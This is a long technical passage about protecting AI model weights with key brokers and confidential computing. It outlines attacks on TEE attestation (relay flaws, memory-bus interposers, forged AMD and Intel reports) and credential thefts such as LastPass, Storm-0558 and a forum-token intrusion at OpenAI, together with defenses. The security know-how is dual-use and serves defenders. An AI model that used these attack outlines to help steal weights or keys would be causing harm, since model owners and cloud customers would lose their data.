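The vulnerability CVE-2026-33697 affects Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on AMD and Intel hardware. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, to exploit it an attacker must first extract the server's temporary private key, for instance through physical access or by observing side effects of the computation. No patch existed when the database published the record in March 2026.

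This condition makes the flaw less alarming than its severity score of 7.5 out of 10 suggests, because an attacker who can read one key from a TEE may also be able to read the data key. But the temporary key can leak in other ways. Sardar and colleagues point out that ordinary software in the virtual machine usually generates it, using random numbers that may be poor. Some AMD Zen 5 processors, for example, could return insufficiently random values while reporting success. An attacker who could predict the temporary key from these values wouldn't have to break into the TEE. Sardar and colleagues don't claim that this happened in any attested TLS product.

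In the exchange at the start of this section, the broker encrypts the data key to pk, so a relay can only carry ciphertext. The exchange still fails if the private key for pk leaks. Generating a new key pair for each request and deleting it after use leaves less time to steal the private key.

An attacker can still divert the exchange to a genuine TEE on their own lab bench, because that machine can produce a valid report with its own public key. To prevent this, the broker has to check which machine is requesting the key. AMD's reports include a chip identifier that the model owner can compare with a list, but participants in IETF discussions asked how anyone would obtain a reliable list. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes proving that a machine belongs to a trusted organisation where physical attacks are infeasible, but the model owner then depends on the cloud provider's physical security again.

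### How vendors and the IETF responded

Sardar and colleagues first told a vendor about the relay attacks in October 2025. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* acknowledged the finding and discussed possible redesigns. In July 2026 the Confidential Computing Consortium archived its vulnerable implementation, and the draft internet standard was withdrawn by its authors. Privasys moved two libraries to attestation after the handshake in September. Edgeless Systems published an advisory, but Sardar and colleagues said that Contrast and Meta's system were still vulnerable that month. Their timeline contains no acknowledgement from Meta.

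The September draft counts 14 published vulnerability records, but three describe the same Cocos AI flaw. It also calls attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing because flaws in attested TLS score higher than several hardware attacks. The scores are a poor basis for this comparison because two of the hardware attacks in the draft's table have no score.

Van Lare (2026), who works for Anjuna, a vendor of confidential computing software, says in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the problem is timing. An attestation made during the handshake comes before the application key exists, so it can't be tied to that key. He recommends attesting the machine first, giving it a secret if it passes, and using the secret to authenticate later connections. This is sound if the secret goes only to a key held inside the TEE. But his claim that diversion "stops being possible" is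 too strong, because an attacker's genuine TEE can also pass attestation and receive the secret.

Sardar favours attestation after the handshake. The client asks for an attestation over the established connection, and the server ties it to a value that both ends derive from the connection's secret. In April 2026 he knew of no attacks on this design, but he co-wrote the proposal to standardise it, and an absence of known attacks is weaker evidence than a proof. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* presents a different method, TLSLatch, which ties the attestation to the current connection and checks the server's identity separately. TLSLatch requires no changes to the application or its TLS library.

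The IETF's working group on attested connections, SEAT, has not settled the dispute. Its charter forbids changes to TLS's messages or key derivation. Eric Rescorla objected in *draft-fossati-seat-early-attestation and the charter* that a proposal for attestation during the handshake would change both. In March 2026, Sheffer, Fossati and colleagues said in *Early Attestation at SEAT, IETF-125* that their revised proposal complied, and asked the group to adopt it. Sardar disagreed, according to the minutes in the IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting*. By 20 September, the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* listed only a document on use cases as adopted. Both protocol proposals were still individual drafts, so an owner building a broker had no agreed standard to follow.

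### Confidential Containers

Confidential Containers is open-source software that adds attestation and key release to Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. It puts each pod, a group of programs that Kubernetes starts together, in its own confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how a pod gets a model's data key:

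1. An Attestation Agent in the virtual machine contacts the Key Broker Service.
2. The agent collects the processor and GPU reports and sends them to the broker.
3. The broker passes the reports to a separate Attestation Service.
4. The Attestation Service compares them with the owner's policy and with reference measurements from a third service. It can ask NVIDIA's or Intel's online service to check the hardware reports.
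5. If the reports pass, the broker returns a token, a digital pass that records the result.
6. The agent uses the token to request the data key, which the broker fetches from a key manager and sends to another program in the virtual machine, the Confidential Data Hub.
7. The Confidential Data Hub gives the key to the inference software, which decrypts the model.

Splitting this work across services lets an owner replace the key manager without rewriting the attestation checks, but it creates more services to protect. Anyone who can change the reference measurements can approve a malicious program without access to the broker. If the owner relies on NVIDIA's or Intel's online service, an outage there can stop new machines from getting keys, and an intruder there could approve false reports. The token needs to expire quickly and be tied to the TEE's public key, because otherwise a thief could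 present it from another machine.

NVIDIA says Confidential Containers doesn't protect against flaws in the application, and that applications must secure their own network connections and storage. The host can also shut down a pod or refuse to run it.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open standard for developers whose customers want to run a model on their own infrastructure. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* quotes OPAQUE's Imran Siddique: "WCM protects the model from the customer." The release consists of a preview specification, a Python toolkit and 91 tests.

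The developer signs the conditions under which a machine may decrypt the weights. WCM gives these conditions a standard form that the customer can also inspect. The exchange with the key broker follows the same basic steps as above, but includes GPU attestations only if the developer requires them.

The developer can withdraw access later, but refusing future requests doesn't remove a key that a machine already has. To remove it, the approved software must request permission at intervals and erase the key and weights if it gets no answer. If the software kept running when it couldn't reach the broker, the customer could keep access by disconnecting the machine.

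OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers hosted by Azure and Google Cloud, and that two independent builds of its toolkit produced identical output across 5,948 files. These are the company's own results, and they don't show that the exchange works on a machine with eight GPUs.

The public demonstration proves much less, because it runs the broker and the workload in a single ordinary Python process, with invented attestations and a placeholder key. The 91 tests also use invented certificate authorities, so the testers can create valid and faulty attestations and check whether the protocol's logic accepts only the valid ones. The tests skip the cryptographic verification of GPU attestations, probably because they are meant to run on any computer and a real GPU signature requires a private key that exists only inside an NVIDIA GPU.

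A broker that accepted every GPU signature could therefore pass all 91 tests. Before trusting a broker, an owner should run it with the actual machine and confirm that it releases a dummy key. The owner should then change one byte of a GPU report, resend an old report, and switch one GPU out of confidential mode, confirming each time that the broker refuses to release the key. Even a broker that passes these checks will release the key to an attacker who has extracted a genuine attestation key, until the manufacturer revokes the attestation key's certificate.

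## When the key that signs the proof is extracted from the hardware

A key broker relies on attestation keys existing only inside genuine chips. Anyone who extracts one can write a report with the contents the broker expects and sign it on an ordinary laptop.

### Where attestation keys come from

The manufacturer sets a secret number in the chip's fuses, tiny elements meant to hold their value permanently. The chip computes its attestation key from this secret, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key.

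In AMD's earlier SEV and SEV-ES, each chip had one attestation key that never changed. Shen and Qin (2026) explain in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that an attacker could load old, flawed firmware, extract the key and sign false reports showing the newest version. Updating the firmware afterwards didn't help because the key stayed the same.

SEV-SNP therefore ties the key to the firmware version. If S is the fused secret, the chip computes a chain of hashes:

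T₂₅₅ = S

T₂₅₄ = Hash(T₂₅₅)

T₂₅₃ = Hash(T₂₅₄), and so on down.

Firmware with security version 20 gets a value based on T₂₀, which is 235 hashes away from S, and the chip erases everything above T₂₀. A thief who obtains T₂₀ can hash it once to get T₁₉, but can't reverse the hash to get T₂₁. The chip runs three such chains in a row, for the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the microcode, and derives the attestation key from the last result. So a key stolen from old firmware can't sign for newer firmware as long as S stays secret.

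AMD issues a certificate for each chip and set of versions, and the broker looks it up by the chip's identifier. Cloud providers can load their own signing key instead, but they deliver it over a channel that the chip's key protects.

Intel's scheme has an extra key between Intel's certificate and the attestation key. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes two SGX enclaves on each TDX machine. The quoting enclave generates the attestation key. The Provisioning Certification Enclave derives a provisioning key, which depends on the processor and its security versions, and uses it to sign the attestation key. Intel certifies the provisioning key. The provisioning key is more useful to a thief than the attestation key, because the thief can use it to sign any number of newly generated attestation keys.

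Each manufacturer also has a root key that all its certificates depend on. A thief with a root key could certify chips that don't exist, but none of the attacks below exposed one.

### What a thief can do with one key

Suppose an attacker has copied the terabyte of encrypted weights and extracted the attestation key from a server they bought. They answer the broker's challenge from a laptop, using a processor report they wrote themselves and signed with the stolen key. The report ties their own public key to the approved measurement, the current firmware versions and a debug setting of "off". For the GPU reports, they rent a machine with eight genuine GPUs in confidential mode and have those GPUs answer the challenge.

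Unless the manufacturer has revoked the stolen key's certificate, every check passes. The broker then sends the data key to the attacker, who decrypts the weights outside any TEE and can read them.

An attacker could use the same key to deceive every other broker that accepts any genuine chip of that model. They can extract the key from their own hardware, take as long as they need, and ruin several chips while learning how.

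### Trusting every chip, or only known machines

An owner can instead list the individual machines that may receive the data key. A stolen key's certificate identifies one chip, so the attacker can't use the key to impersonate another. If the policy lists 10,000 machines, the attacker has to extract a key from one of them, because a key from a server the attacker bought won't be accepted.

The length of the list matters too. Suppose each listed machine has some small, independent chance per year that an attacker gets its key. The chance that the attacker gets at least one is then:

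| Chance per machine | 10,000 machines listed | 40 machines listed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.04% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.0% | 0.004% |

The per-machine chances are invented, but they show why an owner who runs the model on 40 machines shouldn't approve the provider's whole fleet just for convenience.

A list of approved machines doesn't show where a request comes from, so an attacker who has copied a listed machine's signing key can use it anywhere until the owner removes that machine from the list. The broker can catch careless use, for example if a machine that is already running appears to request the decryption key again. An attacker who also controls the host can avoid detection by waiting for a planned restart.

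### Foreshadow and SGAxe

Attacks on SGX attestation keys predate the use of TEEs for large AI models. Foreshadow (2018) exploited the way Intel's processors start working on data before checking whether a program may access it. This left traces in the cache that let software on the same machine read an enclave's memory, including its attestation keys. SGAxe (2020) used a different leak to extract attestation keys from machines that had Intel's latest updates at the time.

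Both attacks needed only software. Intel responded with microcode updates and new attestation keys, which let verifiers reject machines without the fix. *SGX.fail*, a survey, reports that researchers have demonstrated hardware attacks "against nearly every TEE deployment".

### Recording and altering memory traffic

Side-channel attacks like these infer secrets from the effects of a computation. *SGX.fail* traces them back to early work on extracting cryptographic keys. In 2025 researchers targeted the wires between the processor and its memory, where an interposer can record or change the traffic.

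The WireTap attack, developed by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only recorded memory traffic. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the attacker needs physical access to a server that uses SGX and less than $1,000 of second-hand electronics. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the researchers extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes.

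Battering RAM, by KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, altered the memory traffic. It built on BadRAM, a 2024 attack that made two addresses point to the same physical memory. Intel and AMD had responded by checking for such aliases at startup, but Battering RAM creates the alias after that check. KU Leuven said the hardware cost less than 50 euros. Intel acknowledged that Battering RAM gives read and write access to memory protected by SGX, and that both attacks can reach SGX attestation keys.

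Both attacks used older DDR4 memory, and neither Intel nor AMD treated them as flaws to fix. The companies told customers that attacks requiring physical access were outside their products' threat model, SecurityWeek reported. Intel also pointed to the multi-key memory encryption on some of its Xeon processors as additional protection. That encryption, which TDX uses, did not stop the next attack, in October 2025.

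### TEE.fail

*Poster*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes TEE.fail, which extended WireTap to DDR5, the memory in current servers. They built the equipment for the attack from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The attacker also has to control the host's operating system, which a cloud provider already does.

The most damaging result was on Intel. The researchers used the method described earlier, matching repeated ciphertexts in memory, to extract the provisioning key while it signed a single attestation. Intel's own service listed the machine as "UpToDate", meaning fully patched. SGX and TDX both depend on the provisioning key, so the researchers could sign any report for either.

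They then passed NVIDIA's attestation without extracting an NVIDIA key. They presented a report from a GPU in a different computer while running GPU workloads with no TEE protection. Normally the approved software on the processor makes sure that the GPU it checked is the GPU it uses, but if the processor report is forged, this software may not be running.

On AMD, the researchers extracted a signing key that a program was using inside a confidential virtual machine, even though the processor had ciphertext hiding. They didn't report extracting AMD's own attestation key. The result still matters to a model owner because a key broker or inference server also handles keys inside a TEE.

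Protecting attestation keys alone would not have been enough on Intel either. Secret, a blockchain network, gave all its validating machines the same master key. The researchers extracted a different key from one machine's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without attacking the attestation system. An owner who sends one data key to 40 machines takes a similar risk, since a thief needs to break into only one of them.

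In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected, but still considers such attacks out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigation because it also considers them out of scope. Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change the memory encryption of existing processors.

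### Forged AMD reports without physical access

Three attacks on SEV-SNP in 2026 needed no equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes one of them, which ETH Zurich disclosed in April. The attacker controls the motherboard's firmware, which AMD already treats as hostile in its threat model, and uses it to misdirect memory traffic inside the chip. The Secure Processor then fails to set up the reverse map table but reports success. The host can then read and write the virtual machine's memory, switch on debug mode after attestation, or forge the attestation itself. The researchers reported that it worked every time on Zen 5 processors.

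AMD released firmware updates for Fabricked, so a broker can refuse machines that lack them. But in September the same project published XCA's *Mior* (2026), which redirects the Secure Processor's memory traffic to a device the attacker controls. This again leaves the memory protection uninitialised and permits forged reports. Mior is the third attack in about a year to disrupt the setup of the same table, after Fabricked and RMPocalypse, the 2025 flaw mentioned earlier. Requiring a minimum firmware version protects the owner only against the attacks AMD has fixed.

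Shen and Qin recovered the fused secret, S, from an EPYC 7413, a processor from the Milan generation that introduced SEV-SNP. They ran their own code on the Secure Processor by exploiting a flaw that AMD had first disclosed in 2021, then used a weakness in the protection of the fuses. With S, an attacker can compute the attestation key for every firmware version, including versions AMD hasn't released yet.

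AMD replied that it saw no need for action, because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. This answer is hard to accept because AMD's remedy for the 2021 flaw relied on version-specific keys to expose machines running the old firmware, and the theft of S defeats those keys. SEV-SNP was supposed to survive an attacker who had taken over outdated firmware. Shen and Qin claim the result only for Milan, so an owner can respond by refusing to use that generation, but raising its minimum firmware version does not help.

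### DDRop

Before September 2026, attacks on Intel's DDR5 machines could read memory but not change it. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) removed that limit with an interposer board whose parts cost $159, excluding labour and development. The board drops selected writes to memory, so the processor later reads old data that still decrypts correctly. This works because the memory encryption in TDX, SGX on servers and SEV-SNP doesn't check that data is the latest version written. The attacker needs control of the host's software and one brief visit to install the board, after which the attack runs entirely in software.

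On TDX, the researchers dropped the writes that clear a new page table, the structure that determines which physical memory a virtual machine can reach. The table kept contents that the attacker had prepared, which let the attacker's own virtual machine reach any physical address. The researchers used this access for two attacks on the system's guarantees.

One attack switches a victim's virtual machine into debug mode. Each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success, so at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 97 percent of the time. The host can then copy the victim's memory in plaintext and restore the original settings. A broker that checked the debug setting before releasing the data key would have correctly found debug mode off. If the virtual machine has already erased the data key, a host could restart it and wait for the broker to send the key again.

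The other attack gives a malicious virtual machine the measurement of an approved one, so the TDX Module produces a valid report for it. No key leaves the chip, so the attacker can forge reports only on the machine with the interposer, whereas a TEE.fail attacker can extract the provisioning key and use it elsewhere.

TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode, which uses the tags described earlier, blocks the debug attack but not the forged measurement. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on SEV-SNP is more limited, that Intel and AMD both placed the attack outside their threat models, and that no simple software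 patch is feasible.

### Are physical attacks the chipmaker's problem?

The chipmakers' replies have depended more on the access an attack needs than on the damage it does.

| Attack | Access | Result | Maker's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow, SGAxe | Software | Attestation keys | Updates and fresh keys |
| WireTap | Physical | Attestation key | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM | Physical | Access to protected memory | Out of scope |
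| TEE.fail | Physical and host software | Intel provisioning key | Out of scope |
| Fabricked | Host software and firmware | Forged reports | Firmware updates |
| Shen and Qin's attack | Host software and firmware | AMD's fused secret | No action |
| DDRop | Physical and host software | Forged reports, victim's memory | Out of scope |

Intel and AMD can fairly say they never promised more. In its reply to TEE.fail, AMD cites its own technical paper on SEV-SNP, and Intel's engineers wrote in 2021 that SGX on servers no longer protected against hardware attacks on integrity. According to Rezabek and colleagues, both companies exclude active tampering with a running machine from the attacks they defend against.

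Researchers answer that this exclusion removes much of the protection customers pay for. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEEs as separating the party that runs a chip from the party that secures it and the party that controls the data. Chuang and colleagues point out that many applications use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the operator, yet chipmakers rely on the operator for physical security. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that confidential computing is supposed to protect data "even from the cloud provider".

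The two sides agree about what the hardware can do but disagree about whether customers understood it, and the falling price of the attacks has made the misunderstanding more dangerous. RAND advises that TEEs protecting model weights at SL4 and SL5 withstand physical attack, but Intel and AMD say theirs are not designed to.

The exclusion matters most when a model runs on a customer's premises. OPAQUE says its Weight Custody Manifest protects the model from the customer, but a customer who owns the building has plenty of time to install an interposer. In a large cloud datacenter, the people with access to the machine are usually employees whom the provider can vet and supervise, and the provider has a contract with the weights' owner.

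### Guarding and registering machines

Owners need both a guarded site and a broker that refuses machines elsewhere. If the broker accepts other machines, an attacker can extract a signing key from a server at home. The broker's list of accepted machines, though, gives little protection if those machines stand in an unlocked room.

Installing DDRop's interposer takes minutes, so machines need guarding during delivery and repair as well as in ordinary operation. De Meulemeester and colleagues name datacenter insiders, supply-chain tampering and access compelled by law enforcement as possible routes to the hardware. The owner or provider should inspect the memory slots before a machine joins the list and after every repair, and should never let one technician open a machine alone. Measuring the memory's speed could expose equipment like TEE.fail's, which slowed the memory down, but not DDRop's,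 which runs at full speed.

To register a machine, staff at the site should inspect it, request an attestation over a direct connection and record the processor's identifier. Intel's attestations include an identifier unique to the processor, and AMD's contain the chip identifier mentioned earlier. Several people should approve the new entry, as they would any change to the policy. Before a processor leaves the site for repair or resale, staff should remove it from the list, and they should register any replacement as a new machine.

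A cloud customer can't do any of this without the provider, which chooses the physical machine that runs each virtual machine and may move it to another. The customer could rent whole servers and register those, but would lose some flexibility when one fails. Chuang and colleagues report that, after TEE.fail, several blockchain projects were already adopting lists of known processors and location checks.

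### Proving where a machine is

With a proof of location, the provider can vouch for its datacenters without giving every customer a list. Rezabek and colleagues combine the processor's attestation with one from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records which software a machine started and signs the record. The chipmaker certifies the processor, and the cloud provider certifies the TPM.

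An attacker could combine two valid reports from different machines, so the verifier accepts them only if their software measurements match and the TPM's certificate comes from an approved provider. The reports also need to be tied to the same request. Otherwise, an attacker with a stolen provisioning key could rent a genuine cloud machine, obtain its TPM report and forge a processor report to go with it.

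Rezabek and colleagues built this for TDX on Google Cloud servers that customers rent whole, and proved in a formal model that its guarantees hold even if the host's software is malicious. On ordinary cloud virtual machines, the TPM is software, so its security depends on the hypervisor. The design does not yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, because SEV-SNP's reports measure what a virtual machine starts with but not what it loads later.

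The scheme assumes that a cloud provider won't attack its own machines, because discovery would cost it far more in lost business than it could gain. That is plausible for decisions made by the company's management, but much less reassuring if a technician is bribed or a government orders the provider to cooperate and keep quiet. A proof of location stops an attacker who has a server at home, but stopping an insider still depends on the data center's guards.

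### Better hardware

Attacks that depend on repeated ciphertexts would fail if the processor encrypted each write differently, and DDRop would fail if the processor could detect old data. The first version of SGX did both, but only for small memories. Chuang and colleagues call for more research on doing both for large memories. Until chips with such protection are on sale, TDX customers should ask for cryptographic integrity mode, which stops the debug attack, but they should not rely on it to prevent forged measurements.

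Preventing the attack on AMD's fused secret requires different changes. Shen and Qin propose dedicated write protection for the fuses and mixing a hash of the actual firmware into the attestation key. With the hash, malicious firmware would produce a useless key even if it reported a high version number. In exchange, AMD could no longer ship two builds of the firmware under one version number or let new firmware pass attestation with a verifier set to the old version. Neither change protects Milan processors already in datacenters.

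### Revoking a stolen key

Revocation works well once someone knows which key to revoke. Each chip has its own key, so the manufacturer can withdraw one certificate and leave every other machine working. An owner who keeps a list of approved machines can remove the affected one without waiting for the manufacturer.

Key extraction is hard to detect because the chip keeps working and a forged report looks the same as a genuine one. WireTap took 45 minutes, and the request to the broker would take seconds. Revocation days or months later protects only the data keys that the attacker hasn't requested yet. The owner should therefore treat every data key released to that machine's identity since its last trustworthy inspection as stolen.

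Revoking individual keys is too slow when a flaw affects a whole generation of chips. Raising the minimum firmware version handles a flaw like Fabricked, because patched chips get new keys. But a thief who has the fused secret from a Milan chip can compute the new keys too, so the only safe course is to reject the chip.

### Tying the processor to its GPUs

TEE.fail's borrowed GPU report suggests that the broker should also reject processor and GPU evidence unless it shows that the parts belong to one machine. The processor can't supply this proof alone, because an attacker with its key can sign any claim about which GPUs are attached. The GPUs' own signed reports would have to identify the processor they are connected to.

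As a partial defense, an owner can register each processor together with its eight GPUs. An attacker then needs fresh reports from those GPUs and can't use rented ones. But someone who controls the registered machine's host may be able to request the reports and pass them on, so this mainly stops outsiders.

Even a perfect link between processor and GPU wouldn't solve the larger problem, which is that an attacker can forge the processor's report. In the exchange described earlier, the broker sends the data key to the processor's TEE, so an attacker with a forged report can decrypt the weights without a GPU. An attacker could also buy genuine GPUs and connect them to the compromised processor, and the evidence about the connection would then be true.

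The broker could avoid this by using the design where only the accelerator has a TEE and encrypting the data key to the GPUs. An attacker would then gain nothing by forging a processor report, and an interposer on the processor's memory would record only ciphertext. The owner would depend instead on the private keys inside the GPUs, where memory is much harder to reach. The accelerators would also have to handle keys and decrypt a weight file without the processor's help.

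## Protecting the credentials of staff and services that control the keys

An attacker who can log in as somebody in charge of the key broker doesn't need to forge an attestation. The broker and the HSM use authentication keys (passwords, access tokens and private keys) to identify the person or service making a request. With the right authentication key, an attacker can make either one release the data key in the normal way.

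### Who can reach the data key

In the example, the broker asks the HSM to unwrap the data key and sends it to any machine that satisfies the policy. The policy's signers can therefore approve a program that writes the weights to disk. If the policy accepts every image (the packaged software a machine starts from) signed by the team that builds the inference software, that team can also sign an image containing such a program. A policy that lists each approved measurement is safer, but unless the policy's signers can reproduce the build, they have to trust the measurements the release team gives them.

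HSM administrators can't read the wrapping key, but they can create an account with permission to use it. A thief who copies the broker's HSM credential can also request the data key without passing attestation.

The administrators who control the keys probably all sign in through one login service. It gives each of them an access token, a signed statement that the holder has logged in and may do certain things. Anyone with the service's token-signing key can create a valid token in any administrator's name. The help desk can also let someone into an administrator's account by resetting the password.

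| Credential | Holder | What a thief can do | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-signing keys | Security staff | Approve a program that leaks the weights | Signers from different teams |
| Image-signing key | Release team | Sign a leaking program that the policy accepts | Reproducible builds and a public log |
| Login for the source code | Programmers | Insert a leak before the build | Review by another programmer |
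| HSM administrator's login | HSM staff | Let a new account unwrap keys | Approval by two administrators |
| Broker's credential for the HSM | The broker | Unwrap the data key without attestation | Keeping the credential inside a TEE |
| Cloud administrator's login | Cloud staff | Edit the policy of the provider's key service | A key service outside that account |
| Token-signing key | Login service | Impersonate anyone who signs in there | A record of every token issued |
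| Power to reset logins | Help desk | Take over any of these people's accounts | Resets in person, with two approvals |

Suppose an attacker has copied the encrypted weights and their wrapped data key from storage. The attacker phones the help desk, claims to be an HSM administrator who has lost her phone, and gets a new password. The attacker then signs in, creates an account with permission to unwrap keys, and sends the wrapped key to the HSM, which returns the 32-byte data key. The attacker hasn't broken any cipher, and every log entry shows an authorized administrator or an account she appears to have created.

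### LastPass: a decryption key in an engineer's vault

In 2022 a thief stole encrypted backups from the password manager LastPass, along with the keys to decrypt them. LastPass stores customers' passwords in encrypted files called vaults, and kept backups of its customer database in AWS storage. According to My TechDecisions, four engineers had access to the decryption keys.

The attacker targeted one of the four engineers at home. ITPro's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach* describes how the attacker got into the engineer's personal computer through a known flaw in a streaming service's software and installed a keylogger, which records typing. It captured the engineer's master password. A cookie that marked the computer as trusted then let the attacker skip the second login step. The same master password opened the engineer's personal and business vaults, and the business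 vault contained an AWS access key and a decryption key. Assured (2026) explains that this decryption key unlocked a further key, which opened the backups. These two keys worked like the wrapping key and the data key in the example.

Alberta's privacy regulator, Alberta OIPC, quotes LastPass as saying the copying took place between 8 and 22 September. LastPass first reported the breach to the UK's ICO on 30 November, according to the regulator's *Penalty Notice* (2025). LastPass (2023) said it had replaced the secrets the attacker had accessed. But a specialist from the security firm Bridewell told Assured that replacing credentials had been futile because the attacker could still read the vault where LastPass stored the new ones.

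LastPass did not have the keys to its customers' vaults, so the most sensitive data stayed encrypted even after the theft, according to the ICO's *LastPass UK Ltd* (2025). LastPass (2022) acknowledged that other vault data, such as website addresses, had no encryption of its own. Model weights usually have no inner layer of encryption like the one that protected the most sensitive vault data.

A dedicated work computer would have been the simplest safeguard. Assured reports that the ICO criticised LastPass for not requiring staff to separate personal and business accounts. If the business vault had had its own password and opened only on a company-managed computer, the keylogger on the engineer's home computer would have recorded nothing useful. An HSM would have stopped the attacker from copying the decryption key, but not from using the engineer's account to request decryption.

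### Storm-0558: forged tokens from a stolen key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes the group as affiliated with China.

The group had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts. It used the key to sign its own tokens, which Microsoft's servers accepted. Because of a flaw in how the servers checked tokens, these also worked for business and government mailboxes, so the group could get into essentially any account on Microsoft's online email service.

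Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced consumer signing keys by hand, and stopped replacing them that year after a major outage linked to the manual process. It had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active.

Nine months after discovering the intrusion, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key. It had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including an insider who stole the key at its creation and a quantum computer able to break public-key cryptography. In September 2023 Microsoft published what it called the most probable explanation. A signing program had crashed in 2021, leaving the key in a crash dump, a copy of the program's memory that engineers use to find faults. The group could then have reached the dump through an engineer's account.

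But Microsoft had never found a crash dump containing the key. It admitted to the Board in November that the explanation was inaccurate, but didn't correct it publicly until March 2024. Its leading hypothesis was still that a staff mistake had let the key leave its secure environment. The group had been inside Microsoft's corporate network in 2021, but Microsoft had no specific evidence connecting that intrusion to the stolen key, and no logs that could confirm or rule out a connection.

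The Board says that regular replacement would have made the 2016 key invalid by 2023. This would have stopped the attack unless the group could steal a newer key the same way. A record of issued tokens is a stronger defense because it works no matter how the thief got the key. According to the Board, Google gives each token it issues a unique identifier and stores that identifier in a database. Google can then reject a token that has no entry, even if its signature is valid.

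The Board notes that this method doesn't work for outside services that rely on the cloud provider's login system. The method also makes the database a target, because anyone who can write to it can register a forged token.

If the HSM's administrators sign in through a cloud provider's login service, anyone who steals the provider's token-signing key can impersonate the administrators. The model owner can't replace that key or check how the provider stores it.

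### Tokens accepted in the wrong place

In July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron used tokens from OpenAI's public discussion forum to get into OpenAI's private code. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI* reports that they found a bug on 23 July in how the forum's software, Discourse, processed certain image files. They asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to write code to exploit the bug, but it failed. Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day the new model had written working code.

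The researchers used the code to enter the forum's server, where they found users' access tokens. The tokens unexpectedly worked on ChatGPT too, and some belonged to OpenAI employees. The researchers could read files in OpenAI's private code repository through an employee's ChatGPT account. As proof, they proposed a harmless change to a documentation file, which OpenAI did not accept. They reported the problem, and OpenAI fixed it within 14 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*.

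OpenAI said its review had found only "limited reads" of the private repository, and Reuters reported, in a story carried by The Indian Express, that OpenAI said the repository did not contain model weights. But the signed image is built from source code, so an intruder who gets a malicious change accepted could make the approved software leak the weights. Code review by another programmer therefore helps protect the weights.

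Storm-0558 had exploited a similar mistake, in which a consumer key worked for business accounts. The remedy is to put the intended service's name in each token and have every service reject tokens meant for other services. This would have stopped Hacktron at the forum. OpenAI later made a similar change by narrowing what the forum's tokens could do, and it revoked the affected tokens.

Tokens that connect two companies' products carry the same risk. In August 2025, attackers stole tokens from Drift, a chat product owned by the company Salesloft, and used them to copy records from hundreds of its customers' Salesforce accounts without needing the customers' passwords. They then searched the records for further credentials, such as AWS keys. If each token had worked only from Drift's servers, the attackers could not have used it from their own machines. A model owner should apply the same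 restriction to the tokens of any outside product that can reach its key service or source code.

### Making stolen credentials less useful

An HSM can protect a token-signing or policy-signing key as it protects a wrapping key, by using the key without exporting it. An intruder can't copy the key but, with the right permission, can have the HSM sign a false token or policy, which stays valid after the owner removes the intruder. The HSM's log should therefore record exactly what it signed, so that the owner can revoke everything signed during the intrusion.

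Hardware login protects the moment of signing in. A member of staff carries a small device that creates a separate key pair for each website. At login:

1. The website sends a random challenge.
2. The browser adds the website's actual address.
3. The person touches the device, which signs the challenge and address with its private key.
4. The website checks the signature with the public key it stored earlier.

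If an attacker lures the person to a fake website, the browser adds the fake address to the data being signed, so the real website rejects the signature. The Board reports that Google adopted this kind of hardware login, based on the FIDO standard, in its overhaul after a 2009 intrusion.

The protection ends once the person has logged in, because the website then issues a token or cookie that malware can copy. It also fails if the website offers an easier alternative, such as a text message or the trusted-device cookie in the LastPass case. Administrators who control keys should have two hardware devices each, so that losing one doesn't force the help desk to use a weaker method.

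Binding a token to a device makes a copied token useless on any other device. The token identifies a public key, and the device must sign each request with the matching private key, which stays in the device's security chip. AWS uses a related method, in which a customer's software signs every request. The Board says that a captured request can then authorize only the same action again.

Malware on the administrator's own computer can still use a bound token there. Binding also wouldn't have stopped Storm-0558, because a thief with the token-signing key can write a token that names their own device.

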